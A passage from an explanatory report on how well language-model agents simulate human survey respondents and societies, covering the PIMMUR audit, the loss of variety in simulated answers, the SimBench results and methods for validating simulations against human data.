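| 33.3% | 0.534 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.725 |

A few agents helped people agree on how to describe a shape, but a larger share disrupted the group. When agents made up 75% of the group, agreement was strong again, but the group described the shape the way the agents did. It listed triangles and squares, while the group with few agents settled on words like "rabbit" and "sit". Before any interaction, the agents, which ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, gave descriptions much more similar to one another than people's were.

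The participant numbers imply only one group per condition, so some of these differences could be due to chance variation between groups. The experiment also had no group made up entirely of agents, and agreeing on a name for a shape differs from changing one's mind about abortion. Still, anyone simulating this game can use the score of 0.695 as a human benchmark. A simulation could match that score and still have the wrong content, as the groups with 12.5% and 75% agents illustrate.

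The Stanford voting simulation can be compared with a much larger real experiment. On the day of the 2010 US midterm elections, researchers showed Facebook users either a reminder to vote or the same reminder with the faces of friends who had already voted. The experiment covered 61 million people, and the version with friends raised turnout by about 0.4%. According to Kwok, the simulation ranked the two messages correctly: the version with friends raised turnout, and the plain reminder made little difference. But in the simulation, the version with friends raised turnout by 3.9%, roughly ten times the real effect.

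The indirect effect, on people who saw friends' related posts but not the message itself, was instead much smaller in the simulation than in the Facebook experiment. Researchers could correct an overestimated effect by scaling it down, as with the survey experiments earlier, but no single factor can correct both errors. Dividing both effects by ten would correct the direct effect but make the indirect effect even less accurate.

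Shirani suggests that agents give a message their full attention, whereas people soon scroll on to a post about football. He also thinks that people have deeper ties to one another than agents do, and gives the example of seeing his wife vote. The researchers may have added to this second problem by placing profiles on the network at random, which made an agent's neighbours effectively strangers rather than spouses, colleagues and old friends. The main reason to simulate a network is to measure the indirect effect, which depends on these relationships, whereas the direct effect needs only an agent and a message.

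### Six requirements for a simulated society

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026) sets out six requirements for simulations that make claims about human groups. It also reports an audit of 576 simulations from 350 papers published between December 2022 and May 2026. The last column gives the share of simulations that met each requirement, counting only those reported in enough detail to judge.

| Requirement | What it demands | Example of a failure | Met by |
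|---|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents differ in background, values or role | Every agent is a copy of the same assistant | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to what other agents do | The prompt says that ten others chose A | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry past events into later rounds | Each agent acts once | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The prompt does not steer agents towards the result | The prompt asks for confirmation bias | 46.7% |
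| Unawareness | The model cannot tell which experiment it is in | The prompt describes a textbook game | 37.7% |
| Realism | Human data serve as the benchmark | The only benchmark is a theoretical model | 36.1% |

At least 91.1% of the simulations failed one or more of the six requirements, and only 14 met them all. The share reported as meeting the minimal control requirement may be too low, because the language models that judged it agreed only moderately with human judges and tended to count ordinary personality descriptions as steering.

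To test unawareness, the researchers gave each simulation's instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what the experiment was about. The models identified it correctly 65.2% of the time. Older models did so 50.8% of the time in a pilot with 39 papers, which suggests that the problem grows as models improve, although the two sets of papers were different. Simulations of strategic games had the lowest pass rate, at 17.3%.

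A simulation that fails either of these two requirements can produce a result that is not evidence about people. For example, agents prompted to show confirmation bias would reject unwelcome news, and their simulated society would split into camps, even if real people had no such bias. Recognition can cause the same problem without any instruction, because a model that identifies a famous theory can act it out whether or not the theory is true.

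The researchers reran five published simulations to see how much this matters. In one, fake news spread among agents whose prompt asked them to imitate human confirmation bias. Without that instruction, the share of agents believing the news fell from 56% to 33%. Another simulation tested balance theory, which predicts, for example, that the enemy of my enemy becomes my friend. The original prompt listed who liked whom and asked for each agent's new attitude, and some agents named the theory in their reasoning. When agents instead had to work out the relationships from conversation, the share of balanced groups of three fell from 61% to 34%. Hiding the purpose of the experiment accounted for most of that drop.

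Some results persisted. In a simulation of how friendship networks grow, a few agents still collected most of the links after the researchers hid everyone's number of friends and let agents get to know one another by talking. It is also legitimate to give agents an instruction in order to study its consequences. Chuang and colleagues prompted their agents to show confirmation bias, so the divided groups that formed are reasonable evidence of what strong confirmation bias would do to a group, but not that agents resemble people.

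This is a problem for researchers who study misinformation, because agents drift towards the accurate answer without the instruction and obey it when it is included. Chuang and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models on real human discussions. *The PIMMUR Principles* proposes using models trained only on historical text, which should contain no trace of experiments devised later. Such a model could not recognise those experiments, but it would simulate people from the past, not the present.

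## Why simulated people are more alike than real people

Simulated people become more alike when they talk to one another, but they are too alike even when each answers alone. Members of a simulated group agree too much, while simulated groups often differ too much from one another. These errors can cancel out in the total variation, so researchers have to measure variation within and between groups separately.

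### Splitting the variance

The variance of everyone's answers divides exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Suppose half of the town's residents are over 50 and half are under 50, and they answer yes or no to a question about Sunday closing. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance within a group is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of that group answering yes.

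| | Real residents | Simulated residents |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, over 50 | 60% | 95% |
| Yes, under 50 | 40% | 5% |
| Yes, everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Variance within groups | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Variance between groups | 0.01 | 0.2025 |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Between-group share of the total | 4% | 81% |

The simulation matches the overall result and the total variance exactly, so its spread ratio is 1. This ratio adds no information on a yes/no question, because the overall percentage determines the total variance. Age nearly determines a simulated resident's answer but is almost useless for predicting a real resident's.

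Statisticians call the share in the last row η² (eta squared). A high η² can come from either error. For example, if two real groups average 2.8 and 3.2 on a five-point question, with a standard deviation of 1.2 inside each group, η² is 3%. Halving the standard deviation inside the groups raises η² to 10%, with the averages unchanged. Keeping the original standard deviation and moving the averages to 2.4 and 3.6 raises it to 20%. A study that reports η² should therefore also report the gap between the group averages.

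### What the measurements show

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared real respondents to the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey with respondents simulated by two Claude and two Llama models. Political views accounted for about 10% of the variation (η²) in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% among the simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, the figures were about 1.5% and up to 67%.

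Those are extreme cases. When the models gave a single answer per person, the median excess in η² was between 3 and 14 percentage points, depending on the model and survey. Some of that is probably chance, because Chen and colleagues had only about 100 simulated respondents per question. Even if seven political groups answered at random, a sample of that size would produce an η² of about 6%. But chance cannot produce a figure above 60%. The largest gap between groups was also two to four times as large as among real people, which suggests that the simulated groups were too far apart, although small samples inflate this measure too.

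Pew also found exaggerated group differences in its simulated polls, but simulations don't always exaggerate them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) tested 37 models on questionnaires about work. Changing a persona's job role moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with 0.46 among people. Changing its education moved them by 0.33, compared with 0.44. The exaggeration seems worst on questions that touch on politics or identity.

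The lack of variety within groups appears more consistently. In the same 37-model test, the median model's spread ratio was 0.55 on one questionnaire and 0.47 on the other. Peng and colleagues' digital twins varied less than people on nearly every outcome. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which simulated respondents' average answers ranked 22 questions in an order fairly close to people's (rank correlation 0.71), but the simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did.

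Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, measured variety in much smaller groups. "Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd whose views people adopt. The researchers sorted respondents to the 2020 American National Election Studies into 395 subgroups by sex, race, education and religion. They then had GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 answer a question on abortion and one on unauthorised immigrants as a member of each subgroup. Their measure was

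variation ratio = 1 − share of the group giving its most common answer

The table shows how many subgroups had a ratio below 0.05, which means that more than 95% of the subgroup gave the same answer.

| | Abortion | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| People | 40% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | nearly all |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40% | nearly all |

The human figures make real subgroups look more united than they are. The survey had 6,475 respondents, or about 16 per subgroup, and a subgroup with two or three members can easily be unanimous by chance. The true difference between people and models is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

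### Groups as outsiders see them

A simulated group's opinions can also differ from those of the real group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) covers 16 American identity groups and draws on 3,200 participants. Some participants answered open questions as members of a group, and others answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers then asked four models from 2023, including GPT-4, to speak from the perspective of each group.

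When asked what it is like to belong to the group, the models often gave answers that resembled outsiders' imitations of its members more than the members' own answers. Across four models and six measures of similarity, this difference was significant in 18 of 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. One answer about immigration, written as a person with impaired vision, began "While I may not be able to visually observe the nuances". The effect did not appear on more constrained tasks, such as judging whether a message was toxic.

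Wang and colleagues think the cause is online text. People seldom mention their own identity when they write, so text that mentions a group often comes from someone outside it. If so, prompting with a name should work better than prompting with a label, because names do appear beside what people write. Names such as Darnell Pierre did usually bring the answers closer to those of Black participants than the label "Black man" did, though names helped less for White men and women.

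### Giving the likeliest answer

One explanation for the lack of variety is that models give the most probable answer for each persona. If 60% of a group answers yes, a simulation that always answers yes matches 60% of the individuals. A simulation that answers yes 60% of the time matches only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Li and colleagues prove the general case. With *pᵢ* for the share of people choosing option *i* and *qᵢ* for the share of simulated answers choosing it,

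expected share of matches = Σ *pᵢqᵢ* ≤ the largest *pᵢ*

No mixture of answers can beat always giving the most common one. Li and colleagues suggest that training for accuracy therefore produces uniform answers.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't describe how a base model learns. Pre-training uses the same penalty as Centaur's training, −ln of the probability given to what came next. In the group above, a model that gives yes a probability of 60% gets an average penalty of 0.67, while one that gives it 95% gets 1.23, so training pushes the model toward the right proportions. The model can still copy a skew in the text itself, if people with unusual opinions write less or attract fewer readers.

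In instruction-tuned models, the probabilities themselves are already concentrated on one answer, so the lack of variety doesn't come only from the final step, when a program uses those probabilities to pick an answer. At a temperature of 0, the program always picks the most probable option, and a higher temperature lets it pick others. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, raised the temperature from 0 to 1 for a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on World Values Survey answers. This changed 3.7% of the answers and raised the spread ratio from 0.50 to 0.51. Li and colleagues read the probabilities directly and still found near-unanimous subgroups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson raised GPT-4's temperature to 1.4, where it wrote nonsense, and its answers still varied less in meaning than people's.

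Giving a single best guess for each persona has a predictable cost:

spread ratio = √(share of the variance that the persona explains)

If a persona explains a tenth of the variance in people's answers, even the best possible guesses have only 0.32 times the standard deviation of the real answers. Ziaei estimated this ratio at 0.31 for personas that included age, religion and broad values. The fine-tuned model's ratio was about twice that for Western countries, but it was below 0.31 for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, where the model lost variety that the personas contained.

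### The "average persona"

Wu and colleagues call this lack of variety an "average persona", a tendency to reproduce only typical behaviour. They recommend comparing the simulation's mean and variance with human data and limiting conclusions accordingly. If the mean is right but the variance is too low, a simulation can support claims about a group's general pattern, such as the numbers that players most often pick in a guessing game, but not about exact percentages or the path of a single agent. If the mean is also wrong, the simulation provides little evidence about the population.

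Many simulation studies don't compare both the mean and the variance with human data. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 prominent studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen had human data, and all 14 checked the mean, but only nine checked the variance. Most of those nine found less variety in the simulation than among people. Nine of the 21 studies asked questions that depend heavily on variety, such as how markets behave or opinions polarise, but only four of these checked both the mean and the variance. The 95–5 simulation of the town would pass both checks, so a researcher should also run them within each group.

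The answer that a model falls back on need not be the population's average. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes work by Boelaert and colleagues, who found that models' answers to opinion polls varied little and were strongly biased, and that the direction of the bias changed unpredictably from topic to topic.

The evidence fits better with the model using a stereotype for each persona, which would explain both errors. *Plausible but Not Valid* found that models' answers were too coherent, with the model applying a persona's general leaning even to questions that people treat as unrelated. GPT-4's answers on abortion also depended on how much detail the persona included. When the personas gave sex, race and education, the most common answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When religion was added, the most common answer became that the law should allow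 abortion only after rape or incest, or when the woman's life is in danger. GPT-4's results for small groups did not add up to its result for the large group that contains them, although in a real survey they always do.

### SimBench

The largest experiment on variety and training is the benchmark *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025). It combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, personality tests, moral dilemmas and gambles, with participants from more than 130 countries. For each question, a model has to predict the share of a group that chose each option. The researchers tested 45 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters.

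The score compares a model's total variation distance from the human answers with the distance of an even split:

score = 100 × [1 − distance(people, model) ÷ distance(people, even split)]

A perfect prediction scores 100, an even split scores 0, and anything worse than an even split scores below 0. If people divide 70–20–10 over three options, an even split is 0.37 away from them and a model's prediction of 50–30–20 is 0.20 away, so the model scores about 45. Hu and colleagues divide by the even split's average distance over a whole dataset, because its distance on a single question is zero whenever people split evenly.

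The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 34.5. Most of the 45 models scored under 20, including ten that scored below 0. All of these models are now old. Scores rose by roughly the same number of points with each tenfold increase in parameters. Extra reasoning did not help, and Claude scored 39.5 with it.

The models scored best on ordinary attitude questions and worse on choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. On tests of manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than predicting an even split of answers. On questions where groups disagree, the five best models scored 1 to 5 points lower when asked to predict one group's answers instead of the whole population's. The drop was largest, at 10 points, for groups defined by how religious they are.

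Hu and colleagues compared 13 base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people divide evenly. Tuning raised the score by up to 40 points where people agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.94, and became a loss above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a 76–24 split on a yes/no question. A tuned model would therefore tend to do better on a question that 95% of people answer the same way, while its base version would tend to do better on the 60–40 questions that pollsters usually care about.

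Hu and colleagues also estimated that tuning added 6.5 points directly, probably because tuned models follow instructions better, and took away 1.7 points by making answers less varied. Centaur gained less overall than the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B, scoring 8.5 compared with 16.6, but it kept the base model's ability to represent divided opinions.

Some of the difference between the base and tuned models may come from how the researchers got the answers. They read a base model's probabilities for each option but asked tuned models to state percentages, because each kind did better that way.

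### When models looked too varied

An influential early result seems to contradict this. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey to 43 models without giving them a persona. The models favoured whichever answer was labelled A. Averaged over different answer orders, the base models' probabilities were nearly equal for every option. This was true both for a question about sex, where Americans divide evenly, and for one about giving birth in the past year, where nearly everyone answers no. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but even its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

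Averaging explains part of the contradiction. A model that confidently picks the option labelled A, however the options are ordered, looks evenly split once the orders are averaged. The rest is consistent with SimBench, where base models spread their probability widely whatever the question. That spread is nearly right when people disagree, so some of base models' advantage on divided questions may come from it and not from any information about how people answer. The best base model in SimBench scored only 15.9.

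Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also showed that models appear to best represent the groups whose answers are most evenly divided, so a good match with one group is weak evidence that a model has learned anything about it.

### One model, stage by stage

Ziaei followed one model through its training, from the base version of Llama 3.1 70B to Tulu 3, an open series of tuned versions. Each version answered six World Values Survey questions in the role of real respondents from 12 countries.

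| Stage | Exact matches | Spread ratio | Five Western countries | Seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| After instruction tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| After training on preferred answers | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| After further training on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Instruction tuning removed half of the spread and improved accuracy by less than one point. It also opened a gap between Western countries and the others that the base model did not have. Using the base model does not solve the problem, because it varied too much and made larger errors than the tuned versions, so some of its variety was noise.

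The loss was most extreme on a question that asked, on a scale from 1 to 10, whether a man is ever justified in beating his wife. The model with survey training answered 1, for never, for all 1,544 respondents, and so did GPT-4o. Kenyans' real answers averaged 3.44. Researchers cannot use a model to study who holds an offensive opinion if the model cannot produce that opinion.

### Attempts to restore variety

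The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a group's percentages instead of one person's answer. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) notes that models describe a group's answers better than they simulate them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured the improvement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. On the American questions, it fell from 0.06–0.09 with single answers to 0.01–0.02 with percentages. But the differences between groups remained too large. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the median excess in η² on those questions rose slightly, from 8 to 10 percentage points. Percentages also don't provide individual respondents whose answers to different questions fit together.

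Richer personas help to some extent. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) used four scales about retirement to compare agents that received only demographics with agents that also received a person's other survey answers. The agents with survey answers varied more on all four scales. However, richer data did not solve the problem for the mega-study's digital twins.

Li and colleagues propose simulating many narrow subgroups and adding up their answers. This produces more varied answers about abortion, but it relies on differences between groups, which models tend to exaggerate. For women, it lowered GPT-4's accuracy from about 0.5 to 0.35.

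Fine-tuning on a sample of human answers can make simulated people even more alike, depending on what the training rewards. Ziaei trained models on 15 survey questions and tested them on six others. In the table above, training on pairs of answers, one marked as preferable, raised accuracy by 8 points but lowered the spread ratio from 0.64 to 0.50. Another method, used on a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, rewarded each answer in proportion to how many people in the relevant country had given it. The average reward is then Σ *pᵢqᵢ*, which is highest when the model always gives the most common answer, not when it matches the human distribution. The spread ratio fell to 0.21.

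Ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the −ln penalty, reduced the same small model's spread much less, from 0.73 to 0.68, and raised its accuracy by 14.5 points. Kolluri and colleagues' fine-tuned models also moved closer to the human distribution. A researcher with a pilot sample should therefore train on individual answers with that penalty, draw answers from the model's probabilities, and check the spread on questions left out of training.

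Ziaei also tried sending 5% of the questions to the small model that had no survey training. The spread ratio rose from 0.51 to 0.62 overall and from 0.13 to 0.36 for Nigeria. But the small model matched people's answers only 39% of the time, so much of the added variety may be error.

### Turning free text into ratings

Researchers at Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs compared language models with real consumers in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025). They used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans had rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to buy a proposed personal care product. The consumers mostly answered 4 or 5. When the researchers asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for a number, both usually gave 3 and almost never gave 1 or 5.

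The researchers instead had the model write a short reply in words, then converted it:

1. A second model turns the reply into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. The program compares this list with the embeddings of five reference statements, one for each rating.
3. It subtracts the lowest of the five similarities from all of them and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

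If the similarities are 0.50, 0.55, 0.62, 0.70 and 0.66, the reply counts as 0% of a 1, 9% of a 2, 23% of a 3, 38% of a 4 and 30% of a 5.

Maier and colleagues scored the distributions as 1 minus the largest gap between the real and simulated cumulative proportions. GPT-4o's score rose from 0.26 with direct ratings to 0.88 with the method. Its ranking of the products reached 90% of the highest correlation that the noise in the human data allows. The researchers estimated that limit by repeatedly splitting the real respondents in half. Direct ratings had already reached 80%, so the method improved the spread much more than the ranking.

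Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the result may not carry over to other surveys. On a second question, about product relevance, new statements gave a lower but still respectable 82% with Gemini. The simulated consumers reproduced differences by age and income better than those by gender, region or ethnicity. The researchers also expect the method to fail for products that people rarely discuss online.

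A deeper problem with counting this as restored variety is that the spread can come from the conversion rather than from any difference between consumers. If every simulated consumer wrote the same sentence, the program would still spread the answers over four ratings, as in the example above. A good distribution score also doesn't mean that the model ranks products well. When the team left demographics out of the prompt, Gemini's distribution score rose to 0.91, but its score for ranking the products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%.

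### The cost of too little variety

When simulated answers vary too little, any effect measured in standard deviations looks bigger, which misleads researchers who plan a study around it. Suppose the playground message raises support by 0.3 standard deviations among real people. If a simulation gets the raw difference right but halves the standard deviation, about as much as the median model did on the work questionnaires, the effect looks like 0.6 standard deviations.

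With effects in this unit, the earlier rule of thumb for the size of a study becomes 16 ÷ effect² people per group:

| | Effect used for planning | People per group | Chance of detecting the real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human spread | 0.3 | 178 | 80% |
| Simulated spread, halved | 0.6 | 44 | about 30% |
| Halved spread and doubled difference | 1.2 | 11 | about 10% |

The last row adds the doubled differences that GPT-4 predicted for survey experiments. The council could avoid the error in the second row by dividing the simulated difference by a standard deviation measured in people, such as one from an earlier survey on the same scale.

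Exaggerated group differences also cause errors when a company or campaign uses simulated respondents to find the group that holds an opinion most strongly. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found that the simulation picked the wrong group in 50–72% of cases. On the World Values Survey questions, up to 41% of cases showed a large split between groups that barely differ in reality.

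## Checking a simulation before relying on it

A simulation that picks the wrong group for a campaign looks just like one that picks the right group, so the user has to compare its results with responses from people. The standard for that comparison needs to be set before the user sees the simulated results, because afterward it is easy to choose one that they meet. The framework of Hullman and colleagues starts with the simulation's purpose.

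### Decide what the simulation is for

Hullman and colleagues distinguish two ways of using simulated participants. In simulate-then-validate, a researcher uses the model to screen many ideas, then tests the promising ones on people. In validate-then-simulate, the researcher shows that the model matches people in one setting, then treats its answers as human data in a related setting where no human data exist.

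If a council simulates responses to forty messages and tests the best eight on residents, it is simulating and then validating. A bad shortlist wastes some of the experiment, but the council still chooses a message based on how residents respond. If it instead validates and then simulates, for example by checking its simulation against last year's parks survey and then closing the library because the simulated residents approve, no later step would catch a mistake.

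Using simulations to explore ideas carries less risk, but it can still waste money. Many effects in social science are small, with correlations of about 0.1 to 0.35, and most of the hypotheses a researcher could test are false. A slightly biased model can therefore fill a shortlist with false hypotheses. Hullman and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Manning, Zhu and Horton in which simulations estimated 12 causal links in scenarios such as bargaining over a mug. The simulations got the direction right for ten, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller effects. Hullman and colleagues suggest that labs publish how they used simulations to choose a study, together with the human result, so that others can learn how far to trust this method in their field.

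*Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) is fairly positive about simulated participants, but it rules out using them to set the norms of a psychological test, to make decisions about real individuals, or as the only evidence in confirmatory research, which tests a hypothesis stated in advance.

### Choose the quantity, the benchmark and the tolerable error

The use determines what the simulation has to get right. For the library, the options might look like this:

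| Use | What must match people | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing which messages to test | Order of the treatment effects | Earlier experiments on similar messages |
| Deciding how many people to recruit | Size of the effect | Earlier experiments on the same scale |
| Reporting what the town thinks | Share choosing each answer | A random sample of residents |
| Deciding which residents to contact | Correlation across people | Those residents' own answers |
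| Predicting Sunday visits | What people do | Visitor counts |

*Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out that agreement with survey answers cannot show that a simulation predicts behaviour, so the last row needs a different kind of benchmark.

D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026), in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, had four models answer a European Union survey about AI in the role of real respondents. The best model depended on the measure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the smallest errors for individual respondents, but other models sometimes matched the spread of answers better. Several models ranked age and education groups in roughly the right order, though some of them got the overall level wrong. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues chose not to combine the measures into one score, because the weights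 would be arbitrary and a good result on one measure could hide a bad one on another.

The tolerable error depends on the decision. Suppose the council will drop its plan if fewer than half of residents support it, and the simulation puts support at 58%. An error of up to 8 points would not change the decision. Verasight's most elaborate simulated poll missed by 6.6 points on average, but by more than 8 on at least five of its 16 questions, so the council could not rely on a simulation with similar errors.

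It also helps to ask how many real people would do as well. On a question that splits the town evenly, a random sample of *n* people misses by an average of

40 ÷ √*n* points

Surveying about 37 randomly chosen residents would give an error of 6.6 points. If the council can accept that error and reach 37 such residents, it doesn't need a simulation.

### When simulated answers may replace human ones

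Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, set out two conditions for using a model's answers in place of human ones. They treat the model as a black box because nobody can yet predict its performance on a new task from its scores on standard tests.

The first condition is that there is no training leakage, which is hard to ensure with a well-known data set. Ludwig and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first half of the descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and asked it to write the rest. It completed 344 of them word for word. When they told it to ignore anything it knew from after the bill's introduction, it still completed 330, so such instructions don't solve the problem. A model that can't complete a text may still have seen it, because it can learn from a document without being able to recite it.

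There are better ways to rule out leakage or make it harmless:

- Use an open-weight model published before the human study was. Its parameters are fixed, so the study cannot have entered them.
- Use materials that have never been public, such as the council's own unpublished surveys. Sending them to a commercial model carries a risk, because the company may train later models on them.
- Define a family of scenarios and draw the test cases from it at random, as Manning and Horton did with their games. The model may have memorised some of the family, but a random sample contains about the same share of memorised cases, so the measured accuracy is still right for the family.

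A training cutoff doesn't keep a model from finding a study's results if the model can search the web. Luke Hewitt, who worked on the study of 70 survey experiments, told Miller that testing newer models may require an archive of studies that have never been online.

The second condition is that the model's errors leave the estimated quantity unchanged. Even an accurate model can fail to meet it. Suppose half of the town's residents use the library regularly and half don't, and the council wants to know how much the two groups differ in their views on Sunday closing. Both simulations below give the right answer for exactly 90% of the people in each group.

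| | Regular users in favour | Others in favour | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real residents | 30% | 60% | 30 |
| Errors fall at random | 34% | 58% | 24 |
| Errors follow the stereotype | 26% | 64% | 38 |

In the second row, one answer in ten flips regardless of who gave it. This pulls both groups towards 50%, since the larger side has more answers to lose. In the third row, seven of every ten errors among regular users turn a supporter into an opponent, and seven of every ten among the others do the reverse. The overall level of support is exactly right at 45%, but the gap is about a quarter too large. The general rule is

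error in the gap = average error among the others − average error among regular users

which here is 4 − (−4), or 8 points. The same rule applies to a treatment effect, with the two conditions in place of the two groups. In a regression of the answers on one variable *Z*, the error in the coefficient is

Cov(*Z*, error) ÷ Var(*Z*)

so it is zero only if the errors are uncorrelated with *Z*.

Simulating more people makes this worse, because the confidence interval gets narrower around the wrong number. With 320 simulated residents in each group, a 95% interval based on the third row would contain the true gap of 30 points only about 40% of the time. With 3,200 in each group, it almost never would. In a test that Hullman and colleagues describe, Egami and colleagues (2024) got similar figures when they put labels that were 90% accurate into a regression. The coefficient was off by roughly 30%,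 and the 95% intervals covered the true value about 40% of the time.

Ludwig and colleagues prove that even if every simulated answer is close to the human one, the small errors can correlate with the variable under study and bias the results. Only a model that reproduced human answers exactly would avoid this problem in every possible study. Hullman and colleagues conclude that a researcher who could be sure the errors were harmless would no longer need the simulation. For confirmatory research, they recommend collecting some human answers and using them to correct the simulated ones, as the next section explains.

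### Tests that a simulation should pass

Most uses of simulation require only enough evidence to justify the decision, not a guarantee, and some tests provide far more evidence than others.

The most informative test uses human studies that the model cannot have seen and that were not used to choose the prompt. A researcher who tries twenty prompts on the same ten experiments and reports the best one has measured only how well that prompt fits those ten. The researcher can avoid this by choosing the prompt on half of the experiments and testing it on the other half.

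Rewording a question checks whether the model responds to its meaning. The council could ask some simulated residents whether the library should close on Sundays and others whether it should stay open. If 45% favour closing, a little over half should favour staying open. Some people agree with almost any statement, so the council should also put both versions to real residents for comparison. Schröder and colleagues ran a test of this kind with moral scenarios, and the models failed it.

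The test should also include many comparisons where people show no difference, because simulations often produce effects there anyway, as they did in Cui and colleagues' study. Even if a simulation gives no false alarms in 20 such comparisons, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 14% (since 0.86²⁰ is about 0.05).

A score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. In the study of Congress, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a bill would pass the House of Representatives 91.2% of the time. Only 7.4% of the bills passed, so predicting that every bill would fail would have been correct 92.6% of the time.

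The natural baseline for simulated respondents is a lookup table that gives each person the most common answer among real people with the same demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng compared four models with such a table. On American attitudes, the best model only matched it, and all four did worse than a conventional statistical model trained on demographics. On questions about values in 63 countries, the models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the baseline. The baselines learned from human answers to the same questions, so the comparison is fair for a survey that people have already answered but too strict for a new question.

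*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) combines several of these ideas in eleven tests, which its developers ran on nine models using 20 sources of human data. The tests cover survey answers, variation between people, relationships between answers, experimental effects and behaviour. Simple statistical populations serve as controls, which show what a language model adds beyond simple statistics.

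Several popular checks are much weaker. Some researchers ask human judges to tell simulated answers from real ones and treat the judges' failure as a good sign, but a judge reading one plausible answer cannot see that a thousand others are nearly identical. *Plausible but Not Valid* describes a stricter version that trains two statistical classifiers to separate real from simulated respondents. A model's explanation of its answer is also poor evidence, because it can leave out things that changed the answer.

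Agreement with theory can also be an uninformative test. Hullman and colleagues discuss a study of simulated shoppers by Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2023), who took it as a good sign that demand fell as prices rose, as economic theory predicts. Brand and colleagues also found it promising that demand did not always fall, since this left room for discoveries. Because they counted both outcomes in the simulation's favour, the check could not fail.

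*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses the results to decide whether to trust the simulation, correct it, or abandon it. The decision depends on human evidence about the specific quantity being simulated, so a good record on other products or questions would not be enough to trust the simulation for that quantity.

### Repeating the simulation

Rerunning a simulation tests only whether its answers are stable. In *Consistently Wrong*, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr (2026) measured stability and accuracy separately, according to the research centre's blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026). They ran the same survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves, generating 21 synthetic data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruiting three samples of people through the online platform Prolific. Altogether, they had 11,648 observations on 123 variables.

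They compared three ways of generating respondents. The consistency score is the average share of checks on which repeated waves agreed.

| Method | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| All respondents from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Respondents built one after another | 0.75 |
| Varied personas first, then a larger sample | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

The best method was as stable as the human samples. But average agreement with people stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and better methods improved agreement much less than they improved stability. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly reproducible, while opinions of particular products and relationships between variables were much less so.

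A company that judged these simulations by whether this week's results matched last week's would have chosen the third method and still misjudged its customers. Consistency is more useful evidence in studies of people, because separate samples come from the same population, whereas repeated runs of a model share the model's errors.

Results that are stable over three weeks may also change over a year. Ludwig and colleagues cite work by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling (2024), who sent the same prompt to GPT-4o and got results that changed from month to month with no announced update. Researchers can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model and keeping a copy. With a commercial model, the best they can do is record the exact version and save every raw answer. Liu and colleagues' tool does much of this automatically, storing each agent's settings, the text it was given and its raw output,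 so other researchers can trace a result back to individual answers.

### How much the researcher's choices matter

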